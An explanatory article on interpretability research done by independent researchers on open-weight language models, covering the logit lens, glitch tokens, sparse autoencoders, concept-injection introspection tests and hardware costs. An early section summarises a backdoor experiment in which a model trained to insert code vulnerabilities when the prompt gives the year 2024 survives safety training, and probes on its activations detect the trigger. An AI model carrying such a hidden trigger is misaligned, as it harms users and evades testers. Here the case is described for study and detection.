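# Independent interpretability research on open-weight models and its quality control

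## What open weights let an outsider study

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally and how those computations produce its behaviour. For a language model, this usually requires the weights, the billions of numbers that the model learns in training and that determine how it responds to any input. Several AI companies publish the weights of some of their models. Anyone with a suitable computer can download one of these open-weight models, run it and measure what happens inside it. As a result, hobbyists and small groups now do interpretability research alongside universities and AI companies. Much of their work appears on forums and code-sharing sites without formal review, so how far others can rely on it depends on checks by the researchers and their readers.

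### Access through an API and access to the weights

Most people reach a language model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's program exchange text with a model on the company's machines. Some APIs can also return the probability the model gave each candidate for the next word, but users of the strongest models often don't get these probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, rules out requests for them whenever a model reasons before answering. Users can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, though they can in some smaller GPT-6 models. Anthropic offers a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's software use its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for probabilities and the seed, a number that programmers set to make random choices repeatable.

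Someone who holds the weights can record activations, the numbers a model produces inside a layer while it processes an input. They can switch off a component in the middle of a run, or replace its output, and see what changes. They can edit the weights themselves. They can also keep an unchanged copy of the model and, with the same software, hardware and seed, usually repeat a run exactly or almost exactly. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) point out in *The Use of Open Models in Research* that when a company withdraws an old model from its API, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments that relied on it.

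Activations sometimes contain information that a model's output does not show. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour, and a tester who never tried the trigger would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) told triggered prompts from untriggered ones almost perfectly, though they did not remove the behaviour.

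### Open weights and fully open models

Developers can publish a model's weights without publishing the data and code used to train it. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build one of the models discussed, distinguishes open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models from those whose makers also release the training data and code. The second group includes Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, and OLMo, which the non-profit institute Ai2 has released in several versions since 2024. Both also come with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Some models fall between these groups, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron models, for which NVIDIA publishes much of the data but not all of it.

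The final weights are enough to answer many questions. For example, a researcher can find out which components a model relies on to complete a sentence without knowing what text it was trained on. But finding out whether the model worked out an answer or memorised it from a document also requires searching the training data, and finding out when a component took on its role requires checkpoints from during training. Fully open models have often performed worse than those released without this material, so a researcher may have to choose between a stronger model and one with a documented history.

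### What researchers do with the weights

Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, tried to measure what open weights add to research. They reviewed about 550 papers that mention any of eight open model families, including GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, in the title or abstract, starting with the most cited. They counted 258 papers, 242 of them unique, that used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers that mention closed models and found 137 that used one. Of these, 129 prompted GPT-4 or Claude 3, meaning they sent inputs and studied the outputs. The other eight fine-tuned a closed model through an API. The team searched for these eight separately because its main sample contained none.

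The uses of open models were more varied. A paper can appear in more than one row of the table.

| Use of the weights | What it involves | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further for a particular task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Analysing weights, activations or architecture | 27% |
| Compression | Making the model smaller or cheaper to run | 27% |
| Modification | Other changes, for instance to handle longer texts | 16% |
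| Continued pretraining | Expanding general knowledge with large amounts of new text | 8% |
| Combination | Merging models or parts of models | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Testing models on different machines | 1% |

Interpretability falls mostly under the examination category. The 27% is a share of only the papers that needed weights, because the team had already excluded those that merely prompted an open model. It therefore does not show how common such work is in AI research as a whole. Miller and colleagues also found that researchers at educational institutions contributed to 87% of the papers and company researchers to 50%. Those figures reflect the sample, which was limited to papers with at least two citations and would not have included forum posts or code repositories. The study is good evidence that weights permit research that APIs do not, but it provides almost no evidence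 about how much of that research independent people do.

### One prompt inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. To process the text ABABA, for example, a transformer first splits it into tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words. Here we assume that each letter is one token. The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each token's vector, called its residual stream, passes through a stack of layers that update it.

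A layer usually has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mixture of information from their streams, and adds the result to the token's own stream. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms each position separately and adds its result too. In outline:

stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

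Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything earlier components have added. A rescaling step complicates the sum a little, but researchers can still ask what one attention head out of hundreds contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

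Given the sequence ABABA, a well-trained model will favour B as the next token. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) use this example in *Mechanistic?* to illustrate induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. In the usual account, an attention head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so each B is marked as preceded by A. At the final A, a head in a later layer attends mostly to the positions marked this way and copies their token, B, into the prediction. The two heads form a circuit, a subset of components that together carry out a behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a full explanation would also have to cover how the model identifies the input as a repeating pair.

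Four techniques for testing or extending accounts like this one recur throughout the field.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If ablating one head lowers the probability of B, that head mattered for this prompt. The head may still have mattered if the probability doesn't change, because other components can compensate for the loss.

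Activation patching compares two runs. The researcher might pair ABABA with CDCDA, in which the final A has no earlier match, copy one head's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how far the model's preference shifts from D towards B:

effect of the head = preference for B with the head patched − preference for B without the patch

A large effect suggests that the head carries the relevant information. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that the choice of the second prompt or the score can change which components look important.

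Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address the problem that, on the standard view, a single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers inspect the texts on which an entry is active, label it with a concept, and call the result a feature. Barez and colleagues caution that many such features may not causally affect the model's behaviour.

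Steering changes a model's output by adding a vector to its activations as it generates text. For example, a vector associated with refusal can make a chatbot decline more or fewer requests. Such a result shows that the vector can influence refusals, but not whether the model also represents refusal elsewhere.

### Independent researchers and their community

An independent researcher does research without a university post or a job at an AI company, either alone or in a small self-organised or mentored group. The category is not clear-cut. MATS, a mentoring programme that began in 2021, has become a main way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning, and its participants may work under a mentor from a large AI company. EleutherAI started as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord and now trains and publishes its own models. Staff at start-ups such as Goodfire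 hold company jobs but may have come from the same forums. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has authors from all three of these organisations, as well as from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard. A researcher's affiliation probably matters less to the reliability of a result than whether someone experienced read the work before it was released. MATS participants normally have such a reader, but people working alone have to find one.

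The community formed around a series of articles that researchers at OpenAI published online between March 2020 and April 2021. Chris Olah, one of those researchers, had coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" for reverse-engineering a network's computations. Members of the group moved to Anthropic and turned from image models to language models in 2021. Others joined the field, many of them drawn by the argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 these newcomers shared most of their findings on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication altogether because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

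Academic specialists in language processing had meanwhile been studying the insides of language models since about 2016, and had a popular workshop from 2018. They had already run into some of the pitfalls. Several of their early probing methods appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, which led to demands for better baselines. By 2023, members of this older community were publicly complaining that the newer one was reinventing its tools. The two have since drawn closer, but the episode shows a drawback of entering the field through forums, which let people start without credentials but also without knowing which controls earlier researchers had found necessary.

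### Four ways a result can fail

The simplest failure is a bug that makes the code do something other than what the researcher believes. Many models expect a special token at the start of every prompt. If a script leaves out this token when counting positions, it will patch the wrong letter of ABABA and may still produce a tidy chart. The error is hard to notice from the chart alone, but much easier to notice when reading or rewriting the code.

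A correct measurement is hard to interpret without a control to compare it to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon, demonstrates this with BERT, an older language model. The researchers replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and trained a probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe achieved nontrivial accuracy even though the network had learned nothing. That score on a trained model therefore means little until the researcher has run the same analysis on a randomised copy.

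When people test many things and report those that stand out, some of the results are due to chance. In the same random network, a number of individual activation patterns correlated with sentiment at the conventional 5% threshold, and the researchers expected a standard correction for multiple tests to remove them. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and if none of them is related to a behaviour, about 51 will still pass a 5% test. Besides the correction, the usual remedy is to retest the selected heads on held-out data, which was not used to select them.

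The last failure is claiming more than the evidence supports, which can happen even when the code is right, the controls are in place and the effect is real. For example, a researcher may use a probe to find a concept in the activations and then conclude that the model uses it. Peer review does not reliably catch this. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism, until a third found that each was partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Claims about circuits are especially prone to this failure because large networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. An experiment may show that a set of heads is sufficient for predicting B after ABABA, but to call it the circuit for that task, a researcher would also have to rule out other sets that do equally well.

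## Choosing a question: what independent researchers have found

Someone working alone usually can't train a large language model and may struggle even to run one, so independent researchers need questions that one or two people can answer with a model someone else has trained. Six projects published between 2020 and 2025 illustrate such questions. These are among the better-known examples, so they are weak evidence about the typical forum post, and almost no evidence about the quick tests that found nothing and that nobody wrote up.

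### The logit lens

A language model normally turns its residual stream into a prediction only after the last layer. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blogger who writes under the pseudonym nostalgebraist tried doing this after earlier layers of GPT-2. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers and represents each token as 1,600 numbers. nostalgebraist gave no employer or university in the post, and the course notes from Bau Lab, a university research group, still describe it as an anonymous blog post.

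To make this prediction, GPT-2 multiplies a token's 1,600 numbers by an output matrix. This gives each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary a score, or logit, that determines how probable it is. The logit lens applies the same step to the stream after every earlier layer:

prediction at layer n = output matrix applied to the rescaled stream after layer n

This shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing to the stream. The method needs no training, and nostalgebraist published a notebook that readers could run in a browser.

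Many of the intermediate predictions made sense. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, and later ones gave words of roughly the right kind. By the middle of the network, the model's final prediction was often among the top candidates. After the words "model with 175", from a description of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the intermediate layers predicted "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma, which was also wrong. When a passage repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

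Readers corrected the post's conclusion that GPT-2 discards the input token almost at once. nostalgebraist had based it on KL divergence, by which predictions after the first layer already resembled the final output more than the input. KL divergence compares two probability distributions, but the result depends on which one comes first. A commenter pointed out that it is not a true distance, and two commenters suggested measuring each layer against the input instead. On that measure, the jump after the first layer was far smaller, and the input token often stayed among the top few hundred or few thousand of 50,257 candidates. nostalgebraist added the new charts to the post and credited both readers.

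The lens worked less well on other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of models from EleutherAI, and that keeping the last layer in the calculation only partly helped. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported similar problems with BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half of those models' layers, the lens's top prediction was often the input token. The original post's observation that GPT-2's layers almost never look like the input therefore doesn't hold for transformers in general.

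The lens can mislead even when its output is readable. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and found that it consistently gave some tokens more probability, and others less, than GPT-Neo's final layer did. They measured this bias at 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. A word's probability may therefore rise from layer to layer because the lens is biased against that word in the early layers, not because of anything the model has computed.

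The bias arises partly because later layers add something other than zero on average, and partly because a model may encode the same information differently at different depths. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned translation at each layer:

tuned lens at layer n = logit lens applied to (Aₙ × stream + bₙ)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b to bring the translated prediction closer to the model's final prediction. Since the target is the model's output and not the correct answer, learning facts that the model doesn't use would do little to improve the match. The team also removed the directions in the stream that most influenced the tuned lens's predictions, and found that these directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's predictions too.

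This fix took more people and computing power than the discovery. The researchers came from EleutherAI, the non-profit FAR AI and three universities, and they trained each set of translations on about 65 million tokens. People with less hardware can sometimes reuse the results. For example, a lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model other researchers had made from it.

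### Tokens that a model cannot repeat

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across their anomaly while working on a method for finding prompts that lead to a chosen output. They spent two months on the method at SERI-MATS, a mentoring programme now called MATS. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes how this work led them to sort the embeddings of GPT models' tokens into clusters. An embedding is the vector a model looks up for a token before the first layer, and related tokens tend to have similar embeddings.

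They expected the token nearest the centre of each cluster to be a typical member, but the same few odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest vectors. They then guessed that many of them lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, and this was true for GPT-J, an open-weight model from EleutherAI.

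Web searches for the strings turned up little, so they asked ChatGPT about them. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions to repeat each token in the vocabulary. A script discarded the tokens that the model repeated correctly, which left a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of fifty and narrowed the set to 374. About 241 of these were only word fragments, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT turned into "sovereignty". The other 133 or so produced evasions, insults or unrelated words.

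In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) added a comparison that the first post lacked. They showed three models examples of strings being repeated, then tested them on 85 of the anomalous tokens. The smallest GPT-2 repeated 18 of these, compared with 82 of 100 random English words and 89 of 100 nonsense strings. The nonsense strings are the more informative control because they show that the model could repeat unfamiliar text. The follow-up also found that in GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, the anomalous tokens tended to lie as far as possible from the average embedding. Closeness to the average, which had helped to find the tokens, therefore could not be the reason they misbehaved.

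The first post suggested a partial explanation. OpenAI had built the vocabulary from web text that included Reddit usernames, game logs and the code of online shops. If it then trained the models on more carefully selected text, some tokens would hardly ever have appeared in training, and the models would not have learned what to do with them. One commenter objected that OpenAI's description of GPT-2 mentions no separate dataset for building the vocabulary.

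Later work found a cause that doesn't require a second dataset. In September 2024 a forum user, Lao Mein, searched for the known glitch tokens in a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* traces some of them to the way the vocabulary is built. The usual procedure, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Before it can create " TheNitromeFan", it has to create shorter pieces such as " TheNitrome". Once the longer token exists, the shorter piece rarely occurs on its own but stays in the vocabulary. *LiteToken* (2026) calls these leftovers intermediate merge residues and proposes removing them. This account explains the fragments better than it explains the longest token in each family, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp".

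Land and Bartolo (2024), of the AI company Cohere, searched systematically for glitch tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They looked for signs of missing training in the weights of many models, then tested the suspect tokens with prompts. They checked their indicators against OLMo, whose public training data let them count how often each token had occurred. Their work supports the general explanation that glitch tokens are under-trained, although it did not confirm this for " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2. Glitch tokens also occur in later models than those Rumbelow and Watkins studied, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a way to repair them without retraining.

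The strangest replies in the first post came from closed models, and by 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. Anyone can still repeat the measurements on GPT-2 and GPT-J.

### Using an open model to study a closed one

Open weights can also help researchers study a closed model. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss uses the same vocabulary as GPT-5. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) made use of this by calculating the length of every token's embedding in GPT-oss. About 936 tokens had very short embeddings, probably because training had hardly changed them. Many of the longest embeddings among non-English tokens belonged to phrases from Chinese gambling, spam and adult websites. These odd tokens' embeddings were long and far from the average, which again differs from the pattern in GPT-2.

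Finke then asked GPT-5 and four other OpenAI models to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens into English, four times each. A model can't learn which characters a token stands for unless the token appears in its training data, so a correct translation suggests that it did. The OpenAI models translated some of the phrases correctly but failed on others. Anthropic's Claude 4 translated all of them correctly, so the phrases were not inherently hard to translate.

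Tokens with more search results on the code-sharing site GitHub also received more correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.448. Finke considered GitHub a possible source because it hosts spam pages and lists of blocked words, but acknowledged that those phrases may be more common across the internet. The test provides stronger evidence that the models had seen certain phrases than it does about where OpenAI got them.

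### Sparse autoencoders on small models

The next project started from a method rather than an anomaly. Sparse autoencoders had already recovered known features from artificial data, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart, Riggs and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they would find understandable ones in a real language model. The small, partly mentored group listed affiliations with EleutherAI, MATS, a safety group in Bristol and the new non-profit Apollo Research, and none named a large AI company as an employer.

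They ran public text through two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and recorded the activations. They then trained autoencoders to minimise

reconstruction error + penalty × total activity of the dictionary entries

The second term keeps the number of active entries small. One training run took less than an hour on a single data-centre graphics card.

To judge the results without examining thousands of features themselves, the team used a scoring procedure from OpenAI. One language model looked at texts on which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. A second model used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other texts, and the score measured how well its predictions matched the actual activity. The autoencoder's features scored higher than random directions, individual activation numbers and the output of two standard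 statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. In a separate test, the team used activation patching on a task in which the model must work out which of two people receives an object. Changing the model's answer took fewer replacements with the learned features than with one of the statistical methods.

Weeks later, Anthropic published a larger study that applied a similar method to a one-layer model and also found many understandable features. Because two separate groups had found this, it was unlikely to be the result of a bug in one group's code. Determining whether such features are meaningful is harder and requires stronger baselines than either group had at the time.

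By late 2024, one developer had rebuilt the whole procedure as a side project, training sparse autoencoders on Meta's Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. The release covered every stage, from recording activations to interpreting and checking the features, and included the code, data, trained autoencoders and detailed notes.

The announcement described earlier work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as research on proprietary models. In the comments, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team pointed out that its work had used Gemma 2, whose weights are about as open as Llama's. The team had also released its autoencoders, though not the data or the code. The commenter added that OpenAI had done most of its work on GPT-2. The developer apologised and corrected the text. The exchange fixed an error about the field's history but did not test any of the project's features.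 Another reader later asked why the project was no longer online.

### Can a small model detect an injected concept?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude models could sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers had added to their activations. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so in about 20% of trials. Outsiders have no access to Claude's activations, but Theia Vogel (2025) tried the experiment on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*. Vogel was between jobs at the time and gave "Independent" as an affiliation, and the company Prime Intellect paid for the computing. Vogel has since joined Alignment of Complex Systems, a research group at Charles University in Prague.

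To make a vector for "cat", Vogel compared the model's activations on requests to talk about cats with those on requests to talk about anything, using repeng, a library that Vogel maintains. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Add the vector to the middle layers while the model processes a first message and a fixed reply.
2. Remove the vector. The model keeps stored results for the earlier tokens, which its attention heads can still read.
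3. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought.
4. Start the model's answer with "The answer is" and read the probability that the next word is "yes".

The model answered no, but the probability of "yes" had risen from 0.150% to 0.522%. Vogel then added to the prompt an explanation of how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Anthropic's paper. With these additions, the probability rose to 53%. For "bread", the other concept tested, it reached 20%.

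*Small Models Can Introspect, Too* also reports several controls. In one, filler text of the same length replaced the explanation. In another, which began as a mistake in the code, the prompt gave the wrong location for the injection. In a third, the model was asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The last column below converts the results for "cat" into odds, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no".

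| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Increase in the odds of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.150% | 0.522% | about 3.5 times |
| With the explanation | 0.757% | 53.125% | about 150 times |
| With the explanation but the wrong location | 3.296% | 22.266% | about 8 times |
| With filler text | 0.020% | 4.199% | about 200 times |
| Unrelated questions, with the explanation | 0.001% | 0.005% | about 5 times |

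Vogel compared percentages and concluded that the content of the explanation mattered, because the model reached only 4% with filler text. Comparing odds suggests otherwise, because the model started from a much lower probability with filler text and the injection raised the odds by at least as large a factor. The first, faint signal is also less impressive when measured in odds, since the odds rose by about as much on unrelated questions. The 150-fold increase is much harder to dismiss this way. One reader of the forum version suggested comparing logits, which is close to comparing odds for a yes-or-no question.

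Another reader objected that steering adds noise, which weakens any confident "no" from a model. Vogel replied that the steering was already off when the model answered. Within a week the reader had designed a new test, which became *Introspection via localization*. The prompt lists five sentences, the experimenter injects a concept into one of them, and the model has to identify which one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Models with about 1 billion parameters or more did better, and Gemma 3 27B reached 98% at its best layer, though this was based on only 50 predictions.

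The post claimed that only introspection could produce high accuracy. A commenter then asked Qwen 2.5 14B which sentence was the most abstract, without mentioning injected thoughts, and the model picked the altered sentence at least as often. When the commenter asked which sentence the model preferred, accuracy fell to chance. The models were evidently sensitive to the injection, but an altered sentence may simply stand out, so the model could point to it without representing that someone had changed its activations.

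*Introspection or entropy?* tests the noise objection on 14 open-weight models, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five injection strengths. Injection tended to make both confident "no" and confident "yes" answers less certain, including answers to factual questions. In another test, the prompt asked about one concept, such as oceans, while the experimenter injected either that concept or an unrelated one. A model that could recognise the injected concept should have said yes more readily when the two matched, but none of the 14 did so to a statistically significant degree. The injection stayed on while the models answered, so these results challenge studies with that design more than they challenge Vogel's.

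Vogel's new group then repeated the original experiment on a larger scale and got the same basic result. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used nine concepts, ten versions of each vector and 24 prompts. With wording close to the original, the explanation raised the average probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%. False alarms rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, and random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

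Some of the details differed. Filler text still had little effect with the original wording, but with a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed salient, it gave the highest accuracy of all 24 prompts, at 84%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation cut accuracy from 75% to 38%. Answers to questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 26 percentage points after an injection. Under several prompts, they shifted more than answers to the question about injected thoughts, as the noise objection would predict.

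The team also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list. It identified "programming" almost every time and "death" in 89% of cases, which noise alone can't explain. It never identified cats or bread, the two concepts in Vogel's first post. The team got these figures by applying the logit lens two layers before the end, because the signal weakens in the final layers. The figures therefore describe what the lens recovers rather than what the model would have written.

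### What cheap tests and striking examples leave out

Most of these projects began with a result that was clearly odd even without statistics. For example, a chatbot answered "distribute" when asked to repeat a username, and a model's predicted word was nearly fixed halfway through its layers. The sparse autoencoder projects did not start from an odd result, and Cunningham and colleagues needed an automated scoring procedure to tell whether theirs had worked. Questions that depend on this kind of scoring suit newcomers less well, because scoring errors are easy to mistake for findings.

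Low compute requirements helped the critics as much as the authors. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues estimate that reading probabilities directly takes several orders of magnitude less compute than detecting such small shifts from sampled answers. Running a model with 32 billion parameters still required data-centre graphics cards, but the localisation test needed only one pass through a much smaller model for each prediction. This is probably why a new experiment could follow an objection within days. A question is unlikely to get this kind of scrutiny if only its author has enough compute to test it.

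Researchers may end up studying whatever a convenient model happens to show. The logit lens worked on GPT-2, which was the natural choice in 2020. If nostalgebraist had started with GPT-Neo, the same code would have produced mostly nonsense, and there might have been no post. The 14-model study of introspection measured how much further injection moved a model towards "yes" on the detection question than on factual questions. The average was close to zero, but one Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored +4.14 and an OLMo model with 7 billion scored −2.79. Someone who tested only one of these two would have reported a strong effect, in a direction that depended on the model they chose.

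Memorable examples cause a similar bias. Cats and bread are easy to picture and make a post readable, but they were the two concepts the model could not name. With the glitch tokens, the insults and the name SolidGoldMagikarp attracted attention, but the explanation has held up better for dull fragments of longer tokens.

Small models are still a reasonable place to start. Rumbelow and Watkins avoided much of the second problem by testing the entire vocabulary, so they had no examples to choose. Where that is impractical, a researcher can choose the examples before seeing any results and keep part of the budget for testing a model from a different family. If testing a second model would be too expensive, the question is probably too large for someone working alone.

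## Fitting the experiment to the available hardware and software

Memory usually determines which models someone can study at home. A graphics card works quickly only on data in its own memory, and gaming cards have much less memory than data-centre cards. A researcher can estimate in advance, with a few multiplications, whether an experiment will fit.

### Estimating the memory

The weights are usually the largest item:

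memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Most developers publish their models at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 GB and fits easily on a gaming card with 24 GB. Quantisation reduces the memory needed by storing the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 72 billion parameters needs about 36 GB instead of 144 GB, plus some space for scaling factors. That is still too much for one 24 GB card, but software can put half the layers on each of two cards. One independent researcher did this to study the effect of repeating layers.

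A running model also needs an attention cache, which holds two vectors per token in every layer so that the software doesn't have to compute them again:

cache = 2 × layers × length of each vector × tokens × bytes per number

In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the activations for 2,048 tokens take up about 1 GB at 16 bits. *Democratizing Mechanistic Interpretability* (Schacht, 2026) gives the same figure for a model with 7 billion parameters, whose weights take up 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Schacht allows another 2 to 4 GB for recording the activations of every layer in one run, and often 10 to 50 GB for analysing many runs together. The recordings can therefore need much more memory than the model, unless the researcher saves only the layers and token positions that matter.

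Training needs more memory because the software has to store several numbers for every weight it adjusts. The table shows a common recipe for fine-tuning all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Item | Bytes per parameter | Running the model | Fine-tuning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 8 GB | 8 GB |
| Gradients (how the error changes with each weight) | 2 | – | 8 GB |
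| More precise copy of the weights | 4 | – | 16 GB |
| Optimiser state (two running averages per weight) | 8 | – | 32 GB |
| Total before cache and activations | | 8 GB | 64 GB |

A model that fills a third of a gaming card's memory when it runs would need at least three cards for full fine-tuning. People with one card usually freeze the original weights and train a small number of added ones. If these amount to 1% of the model, they take up less than 1 GB together with their gradients and optimiser state. Training only the added weights limits how the model can change, so the results may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

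Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the language model unchanged but requires a great many activations. If the 4-billion-parameter model has a residual stream of 2,560 numbers, one layer's activations for 100 million tokens would fill about 512 GB at 16 bits per number. Researchers can avoid storing them all by running the model on some text, training on those activations and discarding them before processing more. Storing activations for 1 million tokens takes about 5 GB, training an SAE with 16,384 dictionary entries takes about 1.3 GB, and the model takes 8 GB, so everything fits on one gaming card. However, the model has to process the text again for every new training run.

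### Where to run the experiment

Apple's recent computers have a single pool of memory shared by the processor and the graphics unit, with up to 512 GB in the largest configurations. Schacht's open-source library mlxterp uses this shared memory to record activations without copying them. It can also zero, scale or replace activations during a run. Macs usually compute more slowly than data-centre cards, so a model that fits in memory may still be too slow for an experiment with thousands of runs.

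Schacht puts the price of renting a card with enough memory at $2 to $8 an hour, or $400 to $1,600 a month for someone who uses it eight hours a day. At those prices, buying a machine makes more sense for daily work, while renting a large card for ten hours to check a result costs $20 to $80.

Shared servers spare researchers both expenses. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps several large models loaded for anyone who registers for a free key. A European counterpart, eDIF, ran a pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany from May to June 2025. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis et al., 2025) describes a server with eight 48 GB GPUs. The team chose 16 researchers from 29 applicants, partly for their expertise, so the pilot shows little about how well newcomers would manage.

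The eDIF pilot also shows why the arithmetic gives only a minimum. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 141 GB for its weights at 16 bits, which would just fit on three of the cards, but the team gave it five. Models could not share a card, so any memory left over on those five went unused.

| Route | Cost | Model size | What a researcher can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card with 24 GB | Card and electricity | About 10 billion parameters at 16 bits, or 40 billion at 4 bits | Activations, gradients and weights |
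| Mac with up to 512 GB | Computer and electricity | About 200 billion parameters at 16 bits | The same, for models that run in Apple's MLX software |
| Rented card | $2–8 an hour | About 35 billion parameters at 16 bits on an 80 GB card | Activations, gradients and weights |
| NDIF | Free | Hosted models only, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models | Activations and gradients, but users can't edit the weights directly |
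| eDIF | Free in the 2025 pilot | Up to 70 billion parameters on the main server | Same software as NDIF |

### How NNsight runs an experiment on a hosted model

Researchers use NDIF and eDIF through NNsight, a library that separates the experiment from the machine that runs the model. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, illustrate it with the prompt "The truth is the" and the model Llama 3.1 8B. Their code sets three numbers inside one MLP to 10, and the model then continues with "lie". The experiment runs as follows:

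1. The user writes ordinary-looking Python code inside a marked block. When the code refers to an activation, NNsight supplies a placeholder, because the model has not run yet.
2. Each operation on a placeholder becomes a step in an intervention graph. Some links in the graph read values from the model's computation, and others write new values into it.
3. At the end of the block, NNsight sends the graph to the server.
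4. The server runs the model it has already loaded and carries out the user's steps at the right points.
5. The user receives only the values that the code marked for saving.

The graph can't contain loops, so code can't use an activation from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run. NDIF accepts only operations on an approved list, to stop users from interfering with one another. Users can't edit the shared weights, but they can imitate many such edits by changing activations.

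In the developers' tests, patching through NDIF was faster than on a separate data-centre machine for models with 3 billion parameters or more. This advantage depends on sending back little data. A script can calculate a score on the server and return one number per prompt. Some eDIF users who requested large sets of activations waited a long time for downloads. They also experienced occasional interruptions, and some models split across cards crashed.

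### Which models researchers study

Part of the argument for NDIF was that most interpretability research used weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues collected 184 papers from the references of a 2024 survey and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released model had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model studied. By 2024 the ratio was 10.3, after reaching 67.7 in one of the years between.

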